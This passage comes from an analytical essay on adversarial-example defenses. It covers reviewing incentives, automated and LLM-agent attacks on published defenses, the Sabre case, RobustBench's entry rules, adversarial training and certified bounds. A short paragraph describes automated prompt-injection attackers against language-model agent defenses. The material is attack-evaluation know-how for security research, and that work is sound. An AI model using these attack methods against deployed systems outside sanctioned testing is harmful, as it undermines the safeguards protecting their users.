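In the middle row, a broken defense has only about one chance in sixteen of being accepted, which most authors would call strict. The conference still publishes about five of the 75 broken defenses. If authors resubmit each rejected paper to a second conference and then a third with the same odds, about 18 percent of the papers, or 13 to 14 out of 75, eventually get in.

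The calculation overstates weak papers' chances of acceptance in one respect, because reviewers also reject papers for reasons unrelated to the flaw. But it explains how the same reviewing system can seem hostile to defense authors and still give attackers a steady supply of published defenses to break.

Poorly qualified reviewers may also reject sound work. A reviewer who can't judge an evaluation may ask for more attacks as a precaution, which would produce the suspicion without evidence that Eykholt and colleagues complain about. A shortage of experts could therefore explain both the complaint that weak papers are accepted and the complaint that good ones are rejected. Training more reviewers would help with both problems, whereas dropping the standard would help only with the rejection of good papers.

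Carlini reported that reviewers were keeping some defense papers out. He said that many defenses posted online had obvious flaws and were never accepted at a conference, which he considered natural and not worrying. He gave no figures.

### Whether automation makes testing cheaper

If authors don't test properly because they lack time, software that attacks a defense automatically should help. But the main message of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) was that people cannot automate adaptive attacks, because every defense needs an attack tuned to it.

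Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) showed in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* that designing adaptive attacks can be partly automated. They noticed that experts keep reusing the same components, such as BPDA, averaging over randomness, and a handful of loss functions, and they built a tool that searches for a good combination.

It first makes altered copies of the defended model, replacing one step at a time with a smooth approximation or removing a layer, and keeps the copy that produces the best attacks. It uses the copy only to create adversarial examples and always checks them against the real model. Then it tries 64 combinations of attack algorithm, settings and loss function on 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one attack is left. Finally, it looks for a second and a third attack that work on the images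 on which the earlier ones failed.

Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks, on 24 defended models. On ten of them, the tool found adversarial examples for an additional 3 to 51 percent of the images. The results below, all on CIFAR-10, show where the gains came from.

| Defended model | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the automated search |
|---|---|---|
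| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Adversarial training (Wu and colleagues) | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| The same model with random rotation of the image | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| A detector (Stutz and colleagues) | 77.6% | 39.5% |
| The same detector, with eight attacks in sequence | 77.6% | 26.9% |

The search gained the most against new designs and almost nothing against adversarial training. Researchers who propose another variant of adversarial training can run AutoAttack and get a robustness figure that is hard to lower, at least with the attacks in this search. If they propose a new mechanism, the figure may be far too high, and they have to do extra work to find out. Strict evaluation therefore takes more work for the kind of paper that, according to the strong form of the claim, disappeared.

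Automation reduces that extra work. The tool's longer search did better against the detector by Stutz and colleagues than the designers' own adaptive attack, which had left accuracy at 36.9 percent, or 31.6 percent when combined with black-box attacks. The tool ran on a single graphics card, usually for one to seventeen hours.

A small computing budget can still produce misleading results. One defense combined adversarial training with a component that obscured gradients, and the search at first lowered its accuracy only from 64.9 to 63.6 percent. When Yao and colleagues allowed up to 30 seconds per image for each attack, accuracy fell to 17.7 percent, but finding that attack took about 26 hours and running it took another 38. They acknowledged that the tool can only combine components people have given it, so experts would still have to invent new kinds of attack.

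A later approach leaves the whole attack to a language model that can write and run code. *AutoAdvExBench* tests how well such agents break published defenses. To assemble the test, Carlini, Tramèr, and their coauthors narrowed 1,652 candidate papers to 211 that were certainly defenses, came with code, and differed enough from one another. After a few hours of work on each, they could reproduce only 46. Most of the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers stress that this doesn't make those papers wrong, but a reviewer trying to attack the defenses would have run into the same obstacles.

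The 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations. An agent counted as successful if it reduced a model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against 13 percent of the real-world defenses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet against 21 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against 75 percent of a separate set of 24 defenses rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

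The authors split the work into stages, which shows where the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. It made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. The agents never found a remedy when a defense masked its gradients. They also failed on all 16 defenses written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

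By the time *AutoAdvExBench* appeared at ICML in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 could break 30 percent of its real-world defenses, and the best combination of agents could break 37 percent. Nobody appears to have published newer scores on this benchmark. Models have improved a lot since, so these figures probably understate what an agent could do in late 2026.

Even in early 2025, the agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. But this doesn't remove the incentive that Carlini described, because the author still decides when to stop. An agent that fails to break a defense gives only another upper bound on robust accuracy, and an author may be happy to report it. Reviewers have less reason to hope that the attack fails, so cheap agents may help reviewers more than authors.

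Researchers who defend language-model agents already face this choice. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents an automated attacker for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It tested ten defenses and found that fixed attacks often make them look better than they are. *APEX* (2026), which presents another defense, reports that this attacker hardly improved on the original attacks, and discloses that the results were left out of its main tests. It cautions that the finding applies only to the attack and model tried. Readers can't tell whether the defense is strong or the attacker was weak in that setting.

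Automation may eventually do more than recombine parts of old attacks. Yao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that fully automated methods could not find truly new attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since devised attack algorithms against language models that outperform more than 30 existing ones, although the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks.

### What the counts of papers show

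Conferences did not stop accepting defenses, since the published record contains many of them. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) identified more than 400 papers on attacks and defenses at six leading conferences and journals over the previous three years. About 74 percent of the papers in machine-learning venues dealt with defenses, compared with 40 percent in computer-vision venues.

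Defense papers outnumbered attack papers at machine-learning conferences by almost three to one in those three years, which began at about the time the adaptive-attack standard took hold. The standard was developed largely at these conferences, so if it had made defenses in general nearly unpublishable, the shortage should have appeared there first.

These figures rule out a general collapse in defense publishing, but they don't settle the strong form of the claim, which concerns new empirical defenses. Akhtar and colleagues counted every kind of defense together and observed that adversarial training and certified defenses stood out in the machine-learning literature. The 74 percent could therefore include very few new empirical ideas. The survey also gives no comparable percentage for the years before 2018, so we can't tell from it whether the share of defenses rose or fell.

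In a broader and more recent count, Zhang classified the works cited in 16 papers that systematize knowledge about AI security and privacy, a type of survey common in computer security. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. The ratio varied greatly between venues.

| Venue | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
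|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | machine learning | 0.82 |
| ICML | machine learning | 0.84 |
| ICLR | machine learning | 0.95 |
| CVPR | computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | computer vision | 10.00 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | security | 3.00 |
| USENIX Security | security | 3.50 |

Zhang's count, like that of Akhtar and colleagues, shows that machine-learning venues publish relatively more defenses than vision venues do. Zhang suggests that each community's norms help explain the differences. If so, the reviewers most familiar with adaptive attacks were not the least willing to accept defenses.

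The totals depend heavily on which surveys Zhang included. One survey on certified robustness cites 162 defenses and 19 attacks, while another on black-box attacks cites 172 attacks and five defenses. Adding up all the surveys without removing duplicates gives 787 attacks and 563 defenses, or 1.4 attacks per defense. Leaving out the survey on certified robustness raises that ratio to 1.9, and leaving out only the survey on black-box attacks lowers it to 1.1.

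The survey on certified robustness may also account for a good part of the surplus of defenses at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, because researchers publish much of their work on certification at machine-learning conferences. Zhang's figures don't separate certified from empirical defenses, so the surplus could even be misleading about whether new *empirical* defenses became hard to publish.

The count also measures citations, as Zhang acknowledges, so it shows how surveys portray the field, not how much the field produced. A survey may leave out a defense that someone broke soon after publication. Companies may keep their defenses private, while outsiders publish the attacks. Most of the 16 surveys cover other subjects, such as privacy, stolen models or federated learning, where evaluation has a different history.

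In Zhang's yearly totals of papers cited by surveys, attack papers pulled ahead of defense papers around 2016, before the adaptive-attack standard existed. The gap widened between 2017 and 2022 and was largest in 2021. That widening could fit the claim that the standard discouraged defense research, but Zhang suggests that it reflects the growth of AI security as a field, which brought benchmark datasets, more standardized threat models, dedicated workshops and greater visibility at leading conferences. The figures for the most recent years are unreliable because new work takes time to appear in surveys.

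### Two defenses at a leading security conference

In 2023 and 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted defenses whose own results should have revealed that they were flawed. Carlini describes the 2023 paper, without naming it, in his 2024 post. The paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30 percent of the time when the attacker could change every pixel by 2.5. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 was enough to replace any image with any other. The paper also claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90 percent of an image could not fool the model. The images were handwritten digits, which lie almost entirely in that area.

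The 2024 paper, by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, presented Sabre, a defense that filters noise from an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 29 to 11 percent. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found the usual signs of gradient masking. For instance, on a set of recorded spoken words, the model was more accurate under one of the attacks (96 percent) than on unaltered recordings (84 percent).

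The cause was a misuse of BPDA, which attackers normally use to get around gradient masking. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, but the evaluation code replaced it with BPDA's crude approximation, which weakened the attack. Carlini removed the replacement by changing one line. With 100 attack steps instead of seven, accuracy fell to 0 percent on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3 and to 0 percent on CIFAR-10.

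Diallo and Patras responded with new code that first rounded the pixel values, a step their paper had not described. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they had written a smooth version, but a bug made its gradient point away from the adversarial examples. This time the attack needed BPDA, which Carlini added with another one-line change. He again reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0 percent, although he had to train that model himself from their code. Diallo and Patras later sent a third version with about 300 lines of changes, and he broke it by disabling one line.

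The Sabre paper said the defense was almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but its authors had not designed an attack against it. In a reply that Carlini printed in full, they explained that they had understood an adaptive attack to mean choosing the most effective of several attacks for each image. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre "outside the scope of the paper" and had left them for future work.

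Their definition describes per-image scoring, which combines attacks without adapting any of them to the defense. Carlini answered that "adaptive attack" has a standard meaning and that the paper had never stated its own definition.

The authors also defended some of the other results. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to noise in the original recordings, which their filter also removed. Carlini pointed out in his post that leaving the input alone would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. The authors accepted that, in theory, no model can do well on digits at ε = 0.5, but replied that this "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". The perturbation here is a plain grey square, which an attacker can make without any search.

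Reviewers could have caught these problems without running the code. To show this, Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 evaluation checklist and screenshots of the paper's results, and asked what looked suspicious. It identified the impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 and the improvement under attack. Sabre's authors objected that language models make factual errors and should not judge research papers. That is a fair concern about letting a model accept or reject papers, but Carlini had checked these two answers himself.

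The Sabre case is evidence against the claim that strict evaluation standards made empirical defenses nearly unpublishable. Six years after *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a leading conference accepted Sabre, a new empirical defense whose evaluation included no adaptive attack. Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defense before he did, but he limited the offer to the top security conferences because, he suggested, machine-learning conferences accepted too many of them.

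Two papers can't establish an acceptance rate, and Carlini looks for broken defenses. The same program committees may have rejected many other defense papers, including some good ones. Reviewers at a security conference may also know less about this literature than reviewers at ICLR. But his account shows that he was asking for much less than perfection. He wrote that people eventually break most defenses in security, and that this is normal when it takes an interesting new attack.

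### The papers that nobody has counted

The most direct evidence would come from rejected papers. ICLR publishes its reviews on the website OpenReview, including reviews of papers it rejected, so anyone could count how often reviewers rejected a defense because its authors had not run an adaptive attack. Nobody appears to have published such a count, and no individual rejection on those grounds has become well known, though a thorough search might well find such rejections.

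A useful count of rejected defense papers would have to separate objections that reviewers can combine. Reviewers may object that a paper has no adaptive attack or that its attack is too weak, and only these objections directly concern the adaptive-attack standard. They may also object to low accuracy, a narrow threat model, or similarity to earlier work. Because conferences reject most submissions, the count would also need to include defense papers from before 2018 and papers on other topics for comparison.

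The next step would be to attack the rejected defenses, because a rejection rate can't show whether reviewers were right to reject them. If nearly all of them failed, strict reviewing mostly spared readers from false claims, but if a fair number held up, reviewers had been discarding good work. Testing them would probably be slow, since *AutoAdvExBench* found that even published defenses with available code often failed to run.

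Defense papers that were never written are harder to study, because acceptance rates cover only submitted papers. If a conference receives 80 defenses and accepts 20, its acceptance rate is 25 percent whether researchers abandoned no other projects or a hundred. Deterrence could even raise the rate if the researchers who gave up had the weakest results.

Some of those missing papers would be no loss, because the researchers broke their own defense and moved on. A published record of such failures would still save others from repeating them, but conferences seldom accept one. The more serious loss would come from researchers who never tested an idea because they expected reviewers to reject it anyway. Surveying people who left the topic after 2018 could show what they had planned to build and why they stopped, although they might overestimate how well their abandoned ideas would have withstood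 attack.

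## How common benchmarks favored adversarial training

Adversarial training predates the adaptive-attack standard that supposedly pushed researchers into it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues were training networks on adversarial examples in 2014. In 2017, a year before the standard took hold, Aleksander Mądry's group published the version that most later work builds on. The standard can't explain why researchers invented the method, but it might explain why so many kept using it. This could have happened through benchmarks, which need a single attack that works on every entry. Such an attack is easiest to build for adversarially trained models.

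### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst allowed version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here E is the average over images x and labels y, δ is the perturbation, and L is the loss. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the trainer chooses the network's weights to minimize the average of that maximum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with an attack, usually PGD.

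Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the model that leads the main public leaderboard for CIFAR-10. With their settings, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 2,048 labeled images.
2. Add a random perturbation of at most 8/255 to every pixel value.
3. Run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current network.
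4. Compute the loss with the altered images and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.

Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, enough for a pixel value to cross its whole allowed range of 16/255. The network changes slightly after each batch, and the attack starts again from scratch on the next one. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, attacking the images this way makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

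Most variants keep this loop and change one part of it. The best-known variant, TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, changes the loss. It adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to β times a measure of how far the attack moves the model's prediction. A larger β usually makes the model more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

Adversarial training changes only how a network is trained. The finished model is an ordinary network whose gradient an attacker can compute directly, with no cleaning step to approximate, no randomness to average over and no detector to fool. Attackers who know how the network was trained therefore gain little beyond what they could learn from its weights, and a good general-purpose attack is nearly as effective as an adaptive one.

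### Four attacks that need no tuning

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because they thought the field could no longer tell good defenses from bad ones without an independent test. They had noticed that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. AutoAttack removes the choices that designers most often made badly, including PGD's step size.

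The first of AutoAttack's four attacks is Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. The search therefore starts broad and then narrows to the most promising area.

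The second attack is Auto-PGD with a new loss. Cross-entropy fails when a model is extremely confident, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A designer can cause this by accident by scaling up the logits. If a model gives three classes the logits 3, 1 and 0, multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but it raises the probability of the top class from 84 percent to almost exactly 100 percent, and the gradient disappears.

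Croce and Hein's replacement, the difference of logits ratio, is unaffected by the multiplication:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

In the example, it equals −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or about −0.67, both before and after. It becomes positive only when a wrong class scores highest. AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD raises the loss within a fixed bound. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed against some models whose gradients mislead the other three. The attacks run in sequence, each on only the images that survived the earlier ones.

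Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but two models, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD setups on 32 of 43 models, and most of the exceptions showed signs of gradient masking. Automatic tuning works best when the gradient is informative, as it usually is after adversarial training.

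### Whether automated attacks are enough

When Tramèr and colleagues submitted *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* to NeurIPS 2020, two reviewers asked how AutoAttack affected its argument. One asked whether the failures could be turned into automated strategies, since designers might neglect strong adaptive attacks, deliberately or not. The other pointed out that PGD with better settings had broken many of the thirteen defenses, and asked how many needed a custom attack.

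Tramèr and colleagues replied that AutoAttack was a strong baseline but failed to fully break some defenses that they had broken completely. AutoAttack left k-winners-take-all with 19 percent accuracy, for example, while their own attack reduced it to zero. Five of the thirteen defenses tried to detect adversarial examples, and the hard part of attacking those was working out what to optimize.

They also explained how to build a worthless defense that AutoAttack would fail to break. A designer starts with a model on which FAB and Square Attack do badly, then adds a step that rounds the input, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient. An attacker who knew about the rounding could easily get around it.

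Both reviewers said the reply had addressed their concerns, although Tramèr and colleagues left part of the question open by not counting how many of the thirteen defenses needed a specially designed attack. They agreed with the reviewers about adversarial training, which most of the models that Croce and Hein had tested used. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that such models usually need no adaptive attack because they make predictions in the same way as before, and had left adversarial training out of their own study for that reason.

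The automated search by Yao and colleagues later supported this judgment, so authors could credibly evaluate a new training loss with much less work than a new detector required.

### What the leaderboard excluded

RobustBench, which opened in 2020, publicly ranked defenses by their AutoAttack scores. In the paper introducing it, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) wrote that more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples already existed and that it was often unclear which defenses improved robustness. An earlier website, RobustML, had relied on volunteers to submit adaptive attacks, but few did. RobustBench therefore ran a standard attack on every entry and accepted results from outsiders' stronger attacks.

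To make one attack meaningful for all entries, they excluded three kinds of model:

- **Models with zero gradients.** Thermometer encoding is an example. Black-box attacks are weaker substitutes for gradient attacks, and attackers have to fit BPDA to each design.
- **Models that make random choices while classifying.** The answer can change from run to run, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different. Averaging over the randomness often works but is sometimes not enough.
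- **Models that run an optimization loop for each prediction.** Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the closest image that a trained generator can produce. Computing a gradient through such a search is difficult or very expensive.

These rules would have excluded at least four of the seven ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke: thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning, random resizing and Defense-GAN. Both of the adversarially trained defenses that withstood their attacks would have qualified.

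Croce and colleagues gave reasons beyond convenience for excluding these three kinds of defense. They wrote that uncertified versions often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that they knew of no competitive defense based only on zero gradients. They acknowledged that randomness can help and can support certificates. They also acknowledged a "potential bias" in the leaderboard from the rules, but said they valued reliable results over openness to every defense. They promised to lift the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds.

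RobustBench's early home page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, praises adaptive evaluations but calls them "very time-consuming" and says that they "cannot be standardized". A leaderboard that scores every entry the same way can't fully apply the adaptive-attack standard, so RobustBench limited itself to models for which the difference between standardized and adaptive evaluations should be small.

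AutoAttack sometimes missed adversarial examples even for models that followed the rules. It left the k-winners-take-all model with 18.5 percent accuracy, and Croce and colleagues reduced that to 7.4 percent by running Square Attack from 30 random starts. They then programmed AutoAttack to print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level reached by the gradient attacks.

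New components added to adversarially trained models have caused more trouble. RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy under any known attack, so readers can compare three such additions with the models they were added to. One, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. Another, a neural ODE block, passes those signals through a differential equation designed to be stable.

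| Component added | Base model, best known attack | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on the 2021 leader | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three components seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under better-suited attacks, the models with these components scored below their base models. BPDA broke MeanSparse, and adversarial examples made on the base model broke the neural ODE block. The table shows that a gain of one to five points in AutoAttack accuracy can disappear under a better-suited attack when the model contains a new component. It doesn't prove that the components made the models weaker, because the base scores are also only upper bounds on robustness.

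Readers can easily overlook the lower figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls MeanSparse the most robust model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and gives the 75.28 percent score, although the leaderboard ranks the model second because of the later attack.

Researchers still design such additions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares several "plug-in" defenses by attaching them to models trained with plain adversarial training or one of two variants. For one small network, the proposed component raised accuracy by almost five points in the paper's ensemble test. Given what happened to MeanSparse and the neural ODE block, a gain of that size needs to be confirmed with a strong adaptive attack.

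### Where the higher scores came from

Benchmarks may have drawn researchers toward variants of adversarial training. The RobustBench scores below measure how well those variants performed on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. WideResNet is a common type of image network, and the two numbers after the name give its depth and width.

| Year | Network | Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 only | 44.04% |
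| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 only | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | plus extra real photographs | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | plus extra real photographs | 66.56% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | plus 100 million synthetic images | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | plus 50 million better synthetic images | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | plus 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% |

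The model by Bartoldson and colleagues tops the table, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. It scores 7.15 points higher than the 2021 leader.

The largest rise in the table, from 44.04 to 57.14 percent, came without extra training images. The later model had a much larger network and drew on two more years of work on training methods, but the table doesn't separate their effects. Much of the progress after that came from data. The two 2020 models come from the same paper and use the same network, and training on extra photographs raised accuracy by almost nine points. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used a better diffusion model, which generates images by turning noise into pictures step by step. The model they trained on its images beat the 2021 model trained on synthetic images by 4.6 points, with the same network and half as many synthetic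 images. Other training details differed too, so not all of that gain comes from the images.

Model size also affects accuracy. In the 2021 paper that used 100 million synthetic images, accuracy rose from 58.5 percent with a small ResNet-18 to 63.4 percent with WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1 percent with WideResNet-70-16.

New loss functions are harder to credit for the gains. Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 70.69 to 73.71 percent while keeping the TRADES loss and most of Wang and colleagues' recipe. They used more images, a larger network and more computing power. They also found that earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. With the same amount of computation as the 2023 model, a network less than a third as large reached 71.59 percent because it trained on more images.

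A rare direct comparison of losses gives a similar result. Wang and colleagues' model, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images, scored 67.31 percent. A model with the same network and number of images, but a new loss presented at NeurIPS 2024, scored 67.73 percent.

Wu, Song and colleagues varied these factors within one project, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. Their model is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. It reached 74.97 percent accuracy under their own AutoAttack run. The leaderboard doesn't include it as of April 2026, so the official leader may not be the best published model.

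They too trained with TRADES. Their smaller transformer had 56.9 percent accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on CIFAR-10, and 73.8 percent when trained on nine parts generated images to one part CIFAR-10. In a separate test under AutoAttack, raising the TRADES parameter β from 2 to 6 changed accuracy by only 0.6 points. Tripling the training time added 1.2 points.

### What early stopping could match

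Rice, Wong and Kolter published the most damaging result for the variants in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They repeated Mądry and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10 and measured robustness throughout. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8 percent soon after they first lowered the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. By the end of training, it fell to 48.6 percent. The network was still improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones.

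TRADES had reported 56.6 percent accuracy under the same attack, and many saw this as a substantial improvement over Mądry and colleagues' method. But its result also depended on stopping training at the right moment. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES, accuracy peaked at 55.9 percent and fell to 49.4 percent by the end of training. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains from nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training.

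They also tried standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights and blending training images, and found that none worked better than stopping early. Training with additional unlabeled images was the only partial exception, which fits the importance of data in the later scores. They chose when to stop using the test images, which can inflate the result, though the TRADES figure had the same advantage.

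The RobustBench leaderboard provides a check with a stronger attack. Among its models that use WideResNet-34-20 and no extra data, Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model keeps 53.42 percent accuracy. Two methods with new training objectives, learnable boundary guidance and hypersphere embedding, score 53.57 and 53.74 percent. The model from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), in which Pang and colleagues focused on training settings, scores 54.39 percent. In this group, tuning helped more than either new objective.

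The variants made some progress. The best model with that network and no extra data, from 2024, reaches 58.09 percent, 4.7 points more than plain adversarial training with early stopping. Researchers have tried averaging the weights over time, perturbing them during training and choosing images more carefully, among other methods, and some probably helped. But the progress was small for the number of papers, and Wu and colleagues write that robust accuracy stagnated until researchers started using generated data.

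### Whether the benchmarks narrowed research

RobustBench can't have caused the early concentration on adversarial training. Its home page in late 2020 already listed 45 defended models, nearly all from papers written before the leaderboard could have influenced them. Researchers in those years had good reason to choose adversarial training, because it had survived the 2018 attacks when almost all other defenses failed. The adaptive-attack standard did contribute in one sense, because researchers learned from adaptive attacks which methods survived, but that is different from reviewers rejecting promising alternatives.

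The rules also allowed methods that didn't train on adversarial examples, as long as the finished model had useful gradients, made no random choices and ran no optimization loop. Several such methods are on the leaderboard, but they did badly. One that regularizes the slopes of the network's outputs has 0.26 percent robust accuracy, one based on clustering has 0.00 percent, and one called manifold regularization has 1.35 percent.

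The argument that benchmarks narrowed research is stronger for the years since 2020. A new training loss could earn a place on a widely cited leaderboard, but a randomized defense could not, however well it had withstood adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues noted that other papers were already using the leaderboard as a record of the state of the art. Readers who relied on it would see a field made up almost entirely of adversarial training, partly because of the entry rules. Excluded defenses could still appear on the separate AutoAttack leaderboard, which did not impose the three restrictions, but their scores there were open to the doubts that had led to those restrictions.

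The choice of measure favored adversarial training too. The models train against perturbations of up to 8/255, the same limit the benchmark uses to attack them. The benchmark ranks models by robust accuracy, so losing accuracy on unaltered images doesn't lower a model's rank. Bunzel estimates that the CIFAR-10 models at this limit are on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same or a similar network. A method that gave up some worst-case robustness to stay accurate on unaltered images could rank low and still be more useful in practice.

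Two entries in the top ten address the loss of accuracy on unaltered images by combining an accurate ordinary network with a robust one. They classify more than 95 percent of these images correctly while keeping robust accuracy of 68 to 70 percent. New empirical ideas therefore appeared after the benchmark became established, but they built on an adversarially trained model.

The scaling results make any narrowing more costly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images of varying quality and fitted a formula for the loss, which in simplified form is

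L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The exponent β is unrelated to the β in TRADES. Better images lower B and E. The loss never falls below E, however large N and D become, and the formula predicts robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent. The researchers estimated that even with unlimited perfect data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time.

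Some of the remaining errors may be due to the images rather than the model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that the leading model misclassified, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In some, the attack had made the object look like a different animal. When the researchers left those 727 images out, the model's robust accuracy rose from 73.7 to 79.5 percent. There were only three human reviewers, and they were not independent, but their judgments suggest that a perfect score at 8/255 is impossible.

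That leaves a gap of more than ten points between the best models and the predicted limit. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that closing it requires better training algorithms and architectures, because scaling alone would be impractical. Benchmarks that mostly reward improvements to one recipe are therefore a concern. Whether the exclusions did harm depends on how well the excluded defenses worked, and most of them have failed when someone seriously tried to break them with adaptive attacks.

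## Whether the standard drove work on certified defenses

Nobody can break a certified defense within its stated bound, as long as the proof and the code are right. Its designers can report a robustness figure without attacking their own work, and reviewers have little reason to ask for more attacks. If the adaptive-attack standard made empirical defenses harder to publish, certification was an obvious alternative. The dates of the early certification papers, and the reasons their authors gave, allow a partial test of whether the standard led researchers to it.

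### Bounding the network's output

One way to certify a prediction is to track the whole range of allowed inputs through the network and compute limits on the resulting scores. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case within those limits, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

A toy network reads one number x, computes a = 2x and b = x, and gives the right answer whenever a − b is positive. The original input is x = 0.5.

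| ε | Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Computed limits on a − b | True range of a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.4 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

At ε = 0.1 the computed bounds stay above zero, so the network is certified. At ε = 0.3 the network is still robust but isn't certified, because the calculation pairs the smallest a with the largest b, which would require x to be 0.2 and 0.8 at once. This simple method, interval bound propagation, never certifies a network that isn't robust, but its bounds are often too loose, and the looseness can grow from layer to layer.

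Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, found tighter limits. Their networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Where a unit's input could have either sign, they replaced this function with a triangle that contains all its possible outputs. Finding the worst case then becomes a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimization problem. They computed a guaranteed bound on the worst case with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network.

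That made the bound fast enough to compute during training. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) report in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that earlier bounds of this general type were loose except on networks trained against the same bound.

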